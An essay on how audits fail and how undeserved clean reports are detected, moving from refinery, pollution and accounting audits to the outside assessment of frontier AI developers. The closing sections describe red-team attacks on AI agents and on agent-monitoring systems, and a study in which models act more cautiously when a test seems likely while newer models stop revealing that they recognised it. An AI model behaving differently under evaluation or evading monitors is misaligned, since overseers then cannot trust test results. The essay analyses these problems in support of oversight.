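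BP's top executives received a much more positive account. The leader of the Texas City refinery was supposed to report on safety each year to the group's chief executive, but the report went to a vice-president's staff, who merged it with reports from other refineries. Managers above them then combined the result with still more reports. The 2004 version for the chief executive mentioned "real advancements" in safety but left out three major accidents that killed three people at Texas City that year.

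In March 2007 Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" safety audits (Claims Journal, 2007). Better reporting might have helped if they did not get the audits, but it would have done little if they read the audits and failed to act. Two months later Merritt (2007) told Congress that at least one of BP's executive directors had seen audits showing the danger, and that the push for further budget cuts went ahead anyway.

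An independent panel that BP set up on the CSB's recommendation found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, a finding the CSB disputed, as CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007) reported. But warnings can go unanswered even if nobody intends to sacrifice safety. BP's managers paid more attention to injury rates, which were improving, than to the condition of the equipment.

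### What outsiders learned

Neighbours and investors could not read most of these findings, but they could read BP's *Sustainability Report 2003*, which covered the year of the critical audit. The accounting firm Ernst & Young reviewed the report and certified that BP had prepared it in line with principles that included completeness. This review covered the report, not the refinery, but it could easily have reassured a reader.

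An outsider who knows only that a company has regular audits knows very little about its safety, however good the auditors are. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 plants had a serious defect. Suppose auditors find all 200 defects, but only a third of those plants fix them. About 133 plants would still have a defect, or 13.3% of the 1,000 that could truthfully advertise regular audits. That is almost the same as the 13.6% in the original example, in which the auditors missed 60% of the defects and nobody fixed anything. A third is also close to the rate at the Texas City refinery, which by the end of 2004 had closed only 33% of the actions that followed its process-safety accident investigations.

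In this example, the public is falsely reassured because it hears about the audit but not about the findings or the repairs, even though the auditors gave no one a false pass. Following up findings can therefore be as important as making audits harder to deceive.

### What each remedy costs and misses

| Remedy | Main costs | What a determined deceiver can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits | Wasted trips, and less help from staff | Materials stored elsewhere, or anything staff can move while the auditor waits at the gate |
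| Confidential worker interviews | Time, interpreters and protection against retaliation | Facts that only a few loyal people know |
| Direct sampling | Laboratory work and experts to choose the tests | Faults that nobody tests for |
| Deadlines for responses | Staff time, and a temptation to do the easy repairs first | Repairs that exist only on paper |
| Reports to the board | Directors' time and technical advice | Anything the auditor did not find |
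| Publication | Loss of trade secrets, lawsuits and more cautious auditors | Anything the auditor did not find or agreed to leave out |

Unannounced visits work best alongside announced ones. An auditor reviewing a complicated safety system needs the right engineers and documents to be available, which requires notice. Notice may also help a site learn from a well-trained auditor, as the factory studies suggested. An unannounced visit is more useful for checking things that managers can change overnight, such as whether the exits are open. At a dangerous plant the auditor will still need a safety briefing and an escort, so staff may have time to hide small items.

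Workers can reveal hazards that never enter the records. One risk listed in the safety plan at Texas City was that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". Yet when consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 in late 2004, many described dangerous equipment and pressure to keep production going. To get such answers, auditors should choose whom to interview, meet them away from the site, and interview enough people that managers cannot work out who complained.

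Sampling does not depend on anyone's willingness to talk, but the auditor has to control the sample. A company like PIP could keep a batch of approved implants ready for testing, so an auditor would do better to buy implants from a distributor. Raw data is also worth sampling. At Texas City, someone who understood the readings could have checked a few randomly chosen start-up records in a few hours, and would probably have found that workers were overfilling the tower.

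Deadlines work only if someone checks the repairs. The EPA rule that the CSB drew on for Honeywell requires a company to respond within 90 days, but the company can respond with a plan and never finish it. BP's maintenance staff could close a repair order even if nobody had done the work. A closure rate can also mislead, as an audit score can, because a site can close 95 trivial findings and leave five lethal ones open. Auditors therefore need to return and inspect the repairs to the most dangerous faults, which makes the audit more expensive.

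The company also has to expect consequences if it misses a deadline. After the explosion, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined BP over $21 million. BP agreed to correct all the violations and hire an outside expert to audit the whole refinery. In 2009 OSHA proposed another $87 million in penalties, mostly because it believed BP had not corrected hazards covered by the agreement. BP contested the penalties but agreed the following year to pay $50.6 million for those failures.

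Auditors can report directly to the board at little cost, so that managers cannot remove the bad news. The panel that examined BP recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years. Directors who have received a written warning cannot later claim that they did not know, which gives them a personal reason to act. But another audit may not be enough to move directors who are determined to cut costs, so a regulator may need a copy too.

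Publication lets people outside the company apply pressure. The complainants in the Ali Enterprises case wanted full transparency and an end to contractual barriers between auditors and their clients, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory*. The main argument against publishing every audit in full is that it could make auditors and staff less frank. The studies at Texas City were blunt, perhaps because they were written for managers. If BP had expected to publish them, it might have asked for milder ones or not commissioned them.

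A company could instead publish the number of serious findings, how long each has been open, and whether an auditor has confirmed the repair. This would reveal few trade secrets. The refinery's neighbours would have learned from such a report in 2004 that a fifth of its open safety actions were overdue and that a problem with its relief valves had gone uncorrected for about ten years.

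## How undeserved clean reports are found out

Publishing an auditor's findings helps outsiders only if the auditor found something. A clean report looks the same whether the auditor tested every alarm or never visited the site, so exposing an undeserved one requires evidence from outside the report.

### Back-checks

The most direct way to get that evidence is to examine some of the same sites again. If a share q of an auditor's clean reports are false, and someone re-examines n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false pass is

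1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fraction q of clean reports are undeserved, the chance that n back-checks all fall on deserved reports is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 10%, 22 back-checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one undeserved report.

| Share of clean reports that are false | Back-checks needed for a 90% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 34%, as with the Gujarat readings under the old system | 6 |
| 10% | 22 |
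| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

The formula does not include the total number of reports, so an auditor with 5,000 clients needs hardly more back-checks than one with 500. Checking a large auditor therefore costs less per client.

The formula assumes that the second examiner recognises every false pass. If they recognise only half, it takes 45 back-checks instead of 22 to be as confident of catching one. Even when the examiner misses nothing, an auditor with 10% false passes would get through 22 back-checks about one time in ten, so a clean result doesn't prove the auditor reliable. Estimating the rate of false passes takes more back-checks than catching one. If 100 back-checks turned up ten false passes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

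Conditions can also change between the two visits. In the Gujarat experiment, the median back-check came ten days after the audit, and pollution varies from day to day. Duflo and colleagues therefore averaged each auditor's results across pollutants. For each pollutant, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check, and divided it by the normal spread of the back-check readings. They then averaged these scores, giving air and water equal weight. Random changes should mostly cancel out in the average, while consistent under-reporting remains.

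However, averaging cannot correct for plants that clean up on audit days. The Gujarat plants knew when the auditors were coming and could have switched on their pollution controls for the visit. The auditor's low reading and the college's high one would then both be correct. So when a back-check contradicts an audit, the report was a poor guide to the site, but the auditor did not necessarily lie.

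The second examiner also needs to be independent of the first. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were certified to audit a different, more polluting class of plants, so they had no current or future clients to protect among the plants in the study.

### Patterns in the reports

Investigators can look for some signs of false reporting without visiting the site. One is a cluster of results just inside a limit, like the one in the Gujarat readings. Suppose 100 readings fall within 5% of a limit, 80 below and 20 above. If a reading that close were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of 80 or more falling below would be less than one in a billion.

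But a company that adjusts its equipment to just meet the limit would produce the same cluster honestly. The pattern is therefore a good reason to send someone to take new measurements before deciding whether to punish anyone.

Real measurements of a changing process vary, so an auditor who records the same value to the last decimal in three seasons has probably copied it. The dates of visits can also show that some were invented. Each audit team in Gujarat could take on at most 15 plants a year and had to spend about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, so a full load took about 45 days. An investigator could look for teams that reported being at two distant plants on the same day.

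Another warning sign is an auditor who never finds fault, though a short record means little. If 20% of the plants in an industry normally fail, only about 1 in 800 honest auditors would pass 30 in a row, but if 5% normally fail, about 1 in 5 would. A good auditor may also have a clean record because it attracts careful clients. Comparing its results with other auditors' results at the same plants helps to separate lenient auditors from those with careful clients.

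These methods work best on auditors who don't expect them. Once auditors know that a regulator looks for clustered readings and perfect records, they can spread out their invented readings and add a few trivial faults to each report.

### Covert tests

A regulator can also test a certifier by submitting a product that the certifier should reject. Because the regulator already knows the right answer, this directly measures how often the certifier passes defective products.

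The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star, a government label for energy-efficient products, with fake applications. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), its investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist.

Energy Star approved 15 of them. One was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials said probably nobody had read the description, because the online system called for human review only if the numbers looked unusual. Another was an air cleaner whose picture showed a feather duster attached to a space heater. A reviewer did question a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than the best similar product on the list, but accepted an email confirming the figure.

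| Evidence Energy Star required | Products | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's own word | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Verification by a third party | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Sixteen of the products had no outside auditor, so the result should not be taken, as it often is, as a failure of certification in general. The other four are more relevant here, although they are too few to give a reliable rate. Energy Star rejected a fan because officials asked the designated testing body, which had never tested it. It also rejected a light bulb that lacked certification from a designated laboratory. It approved the air cleaner because officials did not ask the safety laboratory whether the product met its standard, even though the investigators had left the laboratory's file number blank.

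GAO did not test what happens after a product goes on sale. Energy Star relied partly on manufacturers to test one another's products, and competitors' complaints had led the Energy Department to challenge LG's tests of its refrigerators. Competitors have the expertise and a strong motive to find false claims, but they can't buy a rival's chemical plant to inspect it, as they can a refrigerator. According to Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, Energy Star changed its standards and certification process after GAO's report.

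Reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph used a similar method on European notified bodies, the type of organisation that approved PIP's quality system. They invented a metal hip implant based on one that had been recalled worldwide, and stated in its file that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. They took the implant to 14 notified bodies in five countries, and its design passed as acceptable, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

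The reporters also heard what certifiers tell a potential customer but would probably not tell an official inspector. An official at a Czech body said his organization was on the side of manufacturers, not patients, though he later said it followed the law. A Slovak body was willing to "cross the line" and give advice, which the rules prohibited. Staff at a Hungarian body said clients rarely "if ever" failed.

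The test is good evidence that the file's warning about toxic metal was not enough to get the design rejected, but it did not produce a pass rate. Asking for a quotation is different from submitting a device for full assessment, and a later check could still have stopped an implant whose design had been judged acceptable.

A regulator can't test an auditor with a fictitious refinery, but it could, with the owner's consent, remove some inspection records from a real one or write an obviously too-high alarm setting into the paperwork, and see whether the auditor notices. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. The planted fault must not put anyone at risk, so this method suits documents and settings better than real safeguards.

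### Watching auditors at work

Accreditation bodies already audit the auditors. They review a certification body's procedures and files, and they send an assessor to watch its auditors during a real audit, which they call witnessing. Someone would also have to fill this role for AI.

An observer can notice things that never reach the file, such as the careless interviews that O'Rourke saw PwC's auditors conduct in garment factories.

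However, auditors know when an assessor is watching, and they may take all the samples that day and skip them the next week. Witnessing is therefore better at exposing auditors who don't know how to do the work than those who choose not to do it. The Gujarat auditors, who reported honestly at some plants and not at others in the same year, would probably have performed well in front of an assessor. A visit also covers only one audit out of perhaps hundreds, and the assessor may share the auditor's blind spots if both learned from the same standard.

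Oversight can still remove weak certifiers. *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that after the fake hip test, the British health secretary promised to fix the system, and the number of notified bodies under the old device rules fell from 75 to 58 over several years. The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests* reports a fall from 81 to 56 and attributes it to higher standards and more cross-auditing of notified bodies and the national regulators that supervise them.

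By either count, the number of certifiers fell by between a fifth and a third. Some may have left because the new requirements were expensive, so the fall doesn't measure how many were incompetent. It also doesn't show which of their old certificates were undeserved. Finding that out would require back-checks of the devices.

### Inspecting audit firms' files

In accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, reviews auditors' completed work. It inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and those with fewer at least every three years. The law requires it to publish a report on each inspection, which no other US regulator with inspection powers has to do, according to an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026).

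PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports that inspectors reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits. They picked 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a special team reviewed the other four to study particular topics, such as work the firm had sent to offshore service centres. Inspectors read only part of each audit, usually the most complex areas or those where auditors often make mistakes.

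The best-known result is the share of audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that, in the PCAOB's view, the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Three of the 64 Deloitte audits had one. In one of the three, at a consumer-goods company, the auditors had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue.

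A Part I.A deficiency means that the auditor's clean opinion was unsupported, but the company's accounts may still have been right. The inspectors have the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, but no direct access to its managers or books, so they often cannot establish that the opinion was false. An auditor deceived by forged invoices might have a complete and convincing file, and could pass the inspection.

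The share is also not an estimate for all of a firm's audits, as the PCAOB warns, because inspectors choose most of the files for their risk. Only the randomly chosen files could give a fair estimate, and none of those 12 had a Part I.A deficiency. By the back-check formula, 12 random files would all come back clean 28% of the time even if 10% of Deloitte's audits were deficient and the inspectors missed nothing.

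### Better audits or softer inspection

In August 2026 the PCAOB published much better inspection results for the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). KPMG had the highest deficiency rate of the four, at 13%, while two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, puts the average for all six firms at 13%, down from 26% a year earlier.

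| Audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |

The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, takes the lower rates as a sign that firms are fixing problems found in earlier inspections (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026). The September 2026 article on CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that the results look too good. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%. The writer puts the odds that chance produced the fall since 2024 at 1 in 14,000, a figure he had the AI model Claude calculate and then checked himself.

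Chance is an unlikely explanation, but there are several others. The published rate is the share of inspected audits that are deficient multiplied by the share of those deficiencies that end up in the report. If 40% of audits are deficient and half of the deficiencies are reported, the published rate is 20%. It falls to 8% if the share of deficient audits drops to 16%, or if the share of deficiencies reported drops to a fifth. Choosing easier files to inspect would also lower it.

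The evidence that inspections became softer is circumstantial. The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft of their report, and the board can then change the findings. The previous year's four reports all had the same date, but in 2026 Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and Ernst & Young's 22 July. The writer suspects that the board removed some findings after firms objected, but admits this is speculation about a confidential process.

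The late dates could have an innocent cause, and a successful challenge could mean that the inspectors' finding was wrong. Inspectors were still reporting many deficiencies at BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, which is evidence against a general collapse of standards but not against leniency towards the largest firms.

Regulators worldwide who inspect the six largest accounting networks found problems in 35% of audits in 2025, up from 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. These figures don't settle whether the American firms have improved, because those firms may have improved while their foreign affiliates got worse, and regulators differ in what they count as a problem.

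The article also criticized the PCAOB for not publishing a staff study explaining the improvement, as it had the year before. In October the PCAOB released a staff report stating that audit quality had continued to improve across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). But the PCAOB's own account of its inspection results cannot establish whether its inspectors have become more lenient.

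The PCAOB could back-check its inspectors by giving current staff some files from 2023 without telling them what their predecessors found. If the current staff reported far fewer deficiencies in the same files, the inspection standard would have changed. Companies' audit committees can already ask the accounting firm whether any findings in the draft report were missing from the final one.

Future rates may be even harder to interpret, because the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual files and more on firms' quality-control systems. He argues that this will reveal whether a firm's system "consistently produces high-quality audits", as quoted in Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved changes to the underlying rule on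 2 November 2026.

He has a point, because a fault in the system can affect thousands of audits and inspectors read only a few dozen files. But auditors at La Porte and Buncefield also examined systems, and did not find out whether the safeguards worked. The change could also make inspections less public. The PCAOB publishes deficiencies in individual audits straight away, but by law it must keep its criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months.

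### Whistleblowers

All these methods depend on an outsider looking in the right place, but someone who took part in a false audit already knows where that is. A junior auditor may have watched a colleague invent measurements, or a plant employee may have moved unapproved materials before the visit. Either can give a regulator the date, the document and the names, which a random back-check would find only by luck.

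Even before the experiment in Gujarat, auditors and plants openly told the researchers that a plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, well below the cost of taking the measurements. These accounts cast doubt on the whole system but did not identify which reports were false.

The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 chairs of company audit committees in 2025 and found that their discussions with auditors about fraud focused on whistleblower hotlines as a key method of detection, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The interviews suggest that chairs take hotlines seriously, but they don't measure how many false audits hotlines expose.

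A lack of hotline tips is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If ten people know about a false report and each has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 40%, or 14% if only three people know. These figures are probably too high, because people who work together tend to keep quiet for the same reasons, such as fear of the same manager. A tip also has to reach someone with the power to reopen the audit, and some tips will be mistaken or malicious.

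Whistleblowers can only report problems they know about. At Buncefield, nobody on site understood that the tank's safety switch needed a padlock to work, so no employee could have warned that the auditors had missed the problem.

### Accident investigations

An accident investigation usually goes deeper than any of these methods. Investigators can take equipment apart, read internal emails and interview everyone involved, which is how the CSB learned what the auditors at La Porte had accepted. But they start only after an accident, often a fatal one, and they rarely examine plants that had undeserved certificates but no accident.

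Accident counts are also a poor way to compare auditors when disasters are rare. Suppose two auditors each certify 200 plants. Each plant certified by the careful auditor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster per year, and each plant certified by the careless auditor has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over ten years, the careful auditor's plants will have one disaster on average, and the careless auditor's will have two. But there is a 39% chance that the careless auditor's plants will have no more disasters than the careful auditor's, and a 14% chance that they will have none.

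A statistical test with the usual 5% threshold would need about 230 years of such data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, nearly 70 disasters would have occurred. Even a careless auditor could often say truthfully that none of the plants it certified has ever exploded.

Counting failures works much better when they are common and someone records them. Registries of joint replacements list each operation to replace a failed implant. According to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, the Australian registry showed from 2007 that the ASR, a metal hip made by DePuy, needed replacing more often than similar hips, and the registry for England and Wales showed the same from 2009. DePuy first responded by advising surgeons to change how they implanted the hip.

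Dangerous plants have no equivalent registry of disasters, but their smaller failures, such as the repeated overfilling of the tower at Texas City, happen often enough to be counted. A regulator who collected records of such failures from every certified plant could check, without waiting for a disaster, whether the plants that got clean reports from an auditor had fewer of them.

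## What outside assessment of AI developers now amounts to

A regulator can count small failures only if it can see the records, and frontier AI developers keep most of theirs private. Outside researchers have still begun to examine these companies by testing models, attacking safeguards, or publishing objections to a company's own account of its risks. Little of this is auditing in the strict sense, because an audit needs criteria written in advance, and AI has few agreed criteria.

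Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field as of January 2026 in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several of them work for organisations that do these assessments, so they know the work well but also stand to gain if companies commission more of it. Where the group had no published sources, it relied on its own experience. They propose four assurance levels and place the best practice of that time at the lowest. Since then Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, have let some assessors see considerably more.

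### Who the assessors are

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research mainly tests whether models deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test companies' models under voluntary agreements.

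The outside assessors are all small compared with the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues put METR at 21 to 50 employees and Apollo at 15 to 20. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Together, specialised outside assessors of frontier AI probably employed only a few hundred people.

Outside assessors' most convincing results are faults they can demonstrate. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out computer tasks for its user. CAISI first thought the holes were useless to attackers, but then built an attack that worked about half the time. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, one employee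 each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

A company can reproduce attacks like these, so nobody has to take the assessor's word that they work. The attacks also show that the company's own staff had missed something, but they don't show how much else the staff missed.

METR's *Featured Research* says that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR therefore has no fees to lose, unlike an auditor paid by the company it audits, but an assessor can also lose access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio, in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that evaluators admit to being cautious so that companies will have them back.

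METR's experience is some evidence against this fear. In May 2026 it published a critical review of an Anthropic report, and by October Anthropic had given it more access than any other assessor. But this is one case, and METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion.

### What assessors see and who decides what they publish

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. Grey-box access includes black-box access, and white-box access includes both.

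| Access | What the assessor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the assessor's inputs |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces before an answer) |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers set during training), its design and its internal activity |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, company documents, and versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions |

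In January 2026, most assessors had only black-box access. They rarely got more than a few weeks for an assessment and often had only days. Some found that, without telling them, a company had updated the model halfway through or had switched to a weaker version when its computers were overloaded. An assessor may then not know which model its results describe. A private contract set the terms of each assessment, and outsiders could seldom read it.

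In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute the redactions in public.

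Other assessors have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Yet according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic lists four conditions that an evaluator of frontier models must meet: expertise, independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions.

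Even a developer without a veto can redact most of what a reader would need to check a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern for safety and business. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

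OpenAI announced its own programme, with four assessors, on 16 November 2026. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the commentator thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

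OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, and can limit its access to agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). METR will have more freedom in one of its two assessments at OpenAI, where it can decide what to investigate and how. That assessment will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed. Transluce, another nonprofit, will study whether OpenAI's safety tests are adequate. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inside of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to consulting than auditing.

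In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

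Access to staff matters because outsiders rarely know which documents to ask for. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors given a million documents can do no more than auditors given none. But in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and go drinking with its staff will find it harder to criticise them. Banks manage a similar risk with resident government examiners, a comparison Anthropic makes, but a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot refuse to let its examiners back in.

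### One review from claim to conclusion

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic claimed that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. A model that could do research without people might advance AI itself, or weapons, faster than anyone could manage the dangers.

The argument had three steps. Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not automate AI research. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so those fields were safe for now too. The overall risk was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they were no longer informative, so the first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

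METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how the review worked. On 6 March Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement. The supplement included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that research was accelerating, the survey questions, and details of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers. METR could ask staff questions in a shared Slack channel. It also drew on its own tests of Claude models and on material from its previous review, which covered Anthropic's report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April, and published the review on 8 May.

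Most of its objections concerned the survey.

| What METR found | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The lowest probability employees could choose for the model replacing an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%". | Someone who thought the chance was 40% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. |
| Five of the 16 did not choose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their replies. | Only people with worrying answers had to explain themselves, which could push the result down. |
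| One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. | The report counted a missing answer as a reassuring one. |
| The survey was headed as a test for a particular danger level and asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". | The wording could have encouraged reassuring answers. |
| The report considered only full automation of research. | If models did all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up dramatically. |

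METR rated each issue by seriousness. A "significant" issue makes a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the report's main conclusion, and a "critical" one would make METR disagree with that conclusion. METR found several significant issues and no critical ones. It agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone (METR, 2026).

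METR was also persuaded because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use exists only after release, so an assessor deciding beforehand whether the model was safe to release could not have used it.

METR disclosed several limits of its review. It saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. It lacked the expertise to judge whether AI research would be automated before research on weapons or hacking. It did not consider whether Anthropic was right to keep the confidential evidence out of the public report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. METR also published two versions of the review, one based on the report as received and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections,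 so readers can see what changed.

This is much better than a clean certificate with no explanation. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found the miscounted answer from the public report. But METR mostly judged whether the company's argument was coherent, and did not build its own case for or against the model's safety. Some later reviews drew on less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight because it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

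### Criteria set by the developer

An AI assessor usually has to use a threshold that the developer chose or invent one, whereas a refinery's auditor can look up the legal limit for a gas. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set one such threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, the company plans to monitor its own AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal.

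In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached its early-warning threshold. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), with about 80% of the speed-up coming from the use of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

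The two sides could honestly disagree about whether research has doubled in speed. The best available measurement of the speedup, made with unusually good access, ranges from a factor of 1.3 to 3, so even careful auditors could reach opposite verdicts.

Many companies' claims are too vague to be tested this way. Brundage and colleagues found that assessors mostly measured what models could do, partly because companies had made few specific, verifiable claims. They also found that the rules for passing a test were often implicit. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is an improvement because it names four claims to examine, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use.

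### Models that change after the assessment

An audit of an AI developer can go out of date faster than an audit of industrial equipment such as a relief valve, because the developer can replace its model in an afternoon. METR's May review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that already existed. Its November review concerned models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. The data METR saw for its assessment of Anthropic's research included scores for three internal models that were better than anything available to the public.

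Earlier results may also no longer apply after smaller changes, such as when a developer retrains a model slightly, gives it new tools, or lets several copies work together. Assessors can run automatic checks for changes in a model's characteristic answers, and Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool that does this. These checks can show that a report is out of date, but someone then has to repeat the assessment.

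### Models that recognise a test

Factory managers can tidy up before an announced audit. A similar problem can arise with an AI model, without anyone at the company intending it, if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

In August 2026 researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that when the user appeared to work at an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning was longer and more critical, though the differences were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer did, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. An assessor who searches the reasoning text for signs of recognition could therefore find none and wrongly conclude that the test had been realistic.

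The experiment measured how models respond to a user's apparent identity, which is not quite the same as whether they recognise a safety test. Responses could also differ little on average but greatly in a few dangerous situations. The experiment is good evidence that models can change their responses depending on who seems to be asking, but it doesn't establish how often this makes a dangerous model look safe.

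In a hypothetical example, a model does something dangerous in 1% of the tasks people give it. If it behaves the same way in tests, an assessor who runs 300 tests has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If it recognises nine in ten of the tests as tests and avoids the behaviour in those, the rate in testing falls to 0.1% and the assessor's chance of seeing it falls to 26%.

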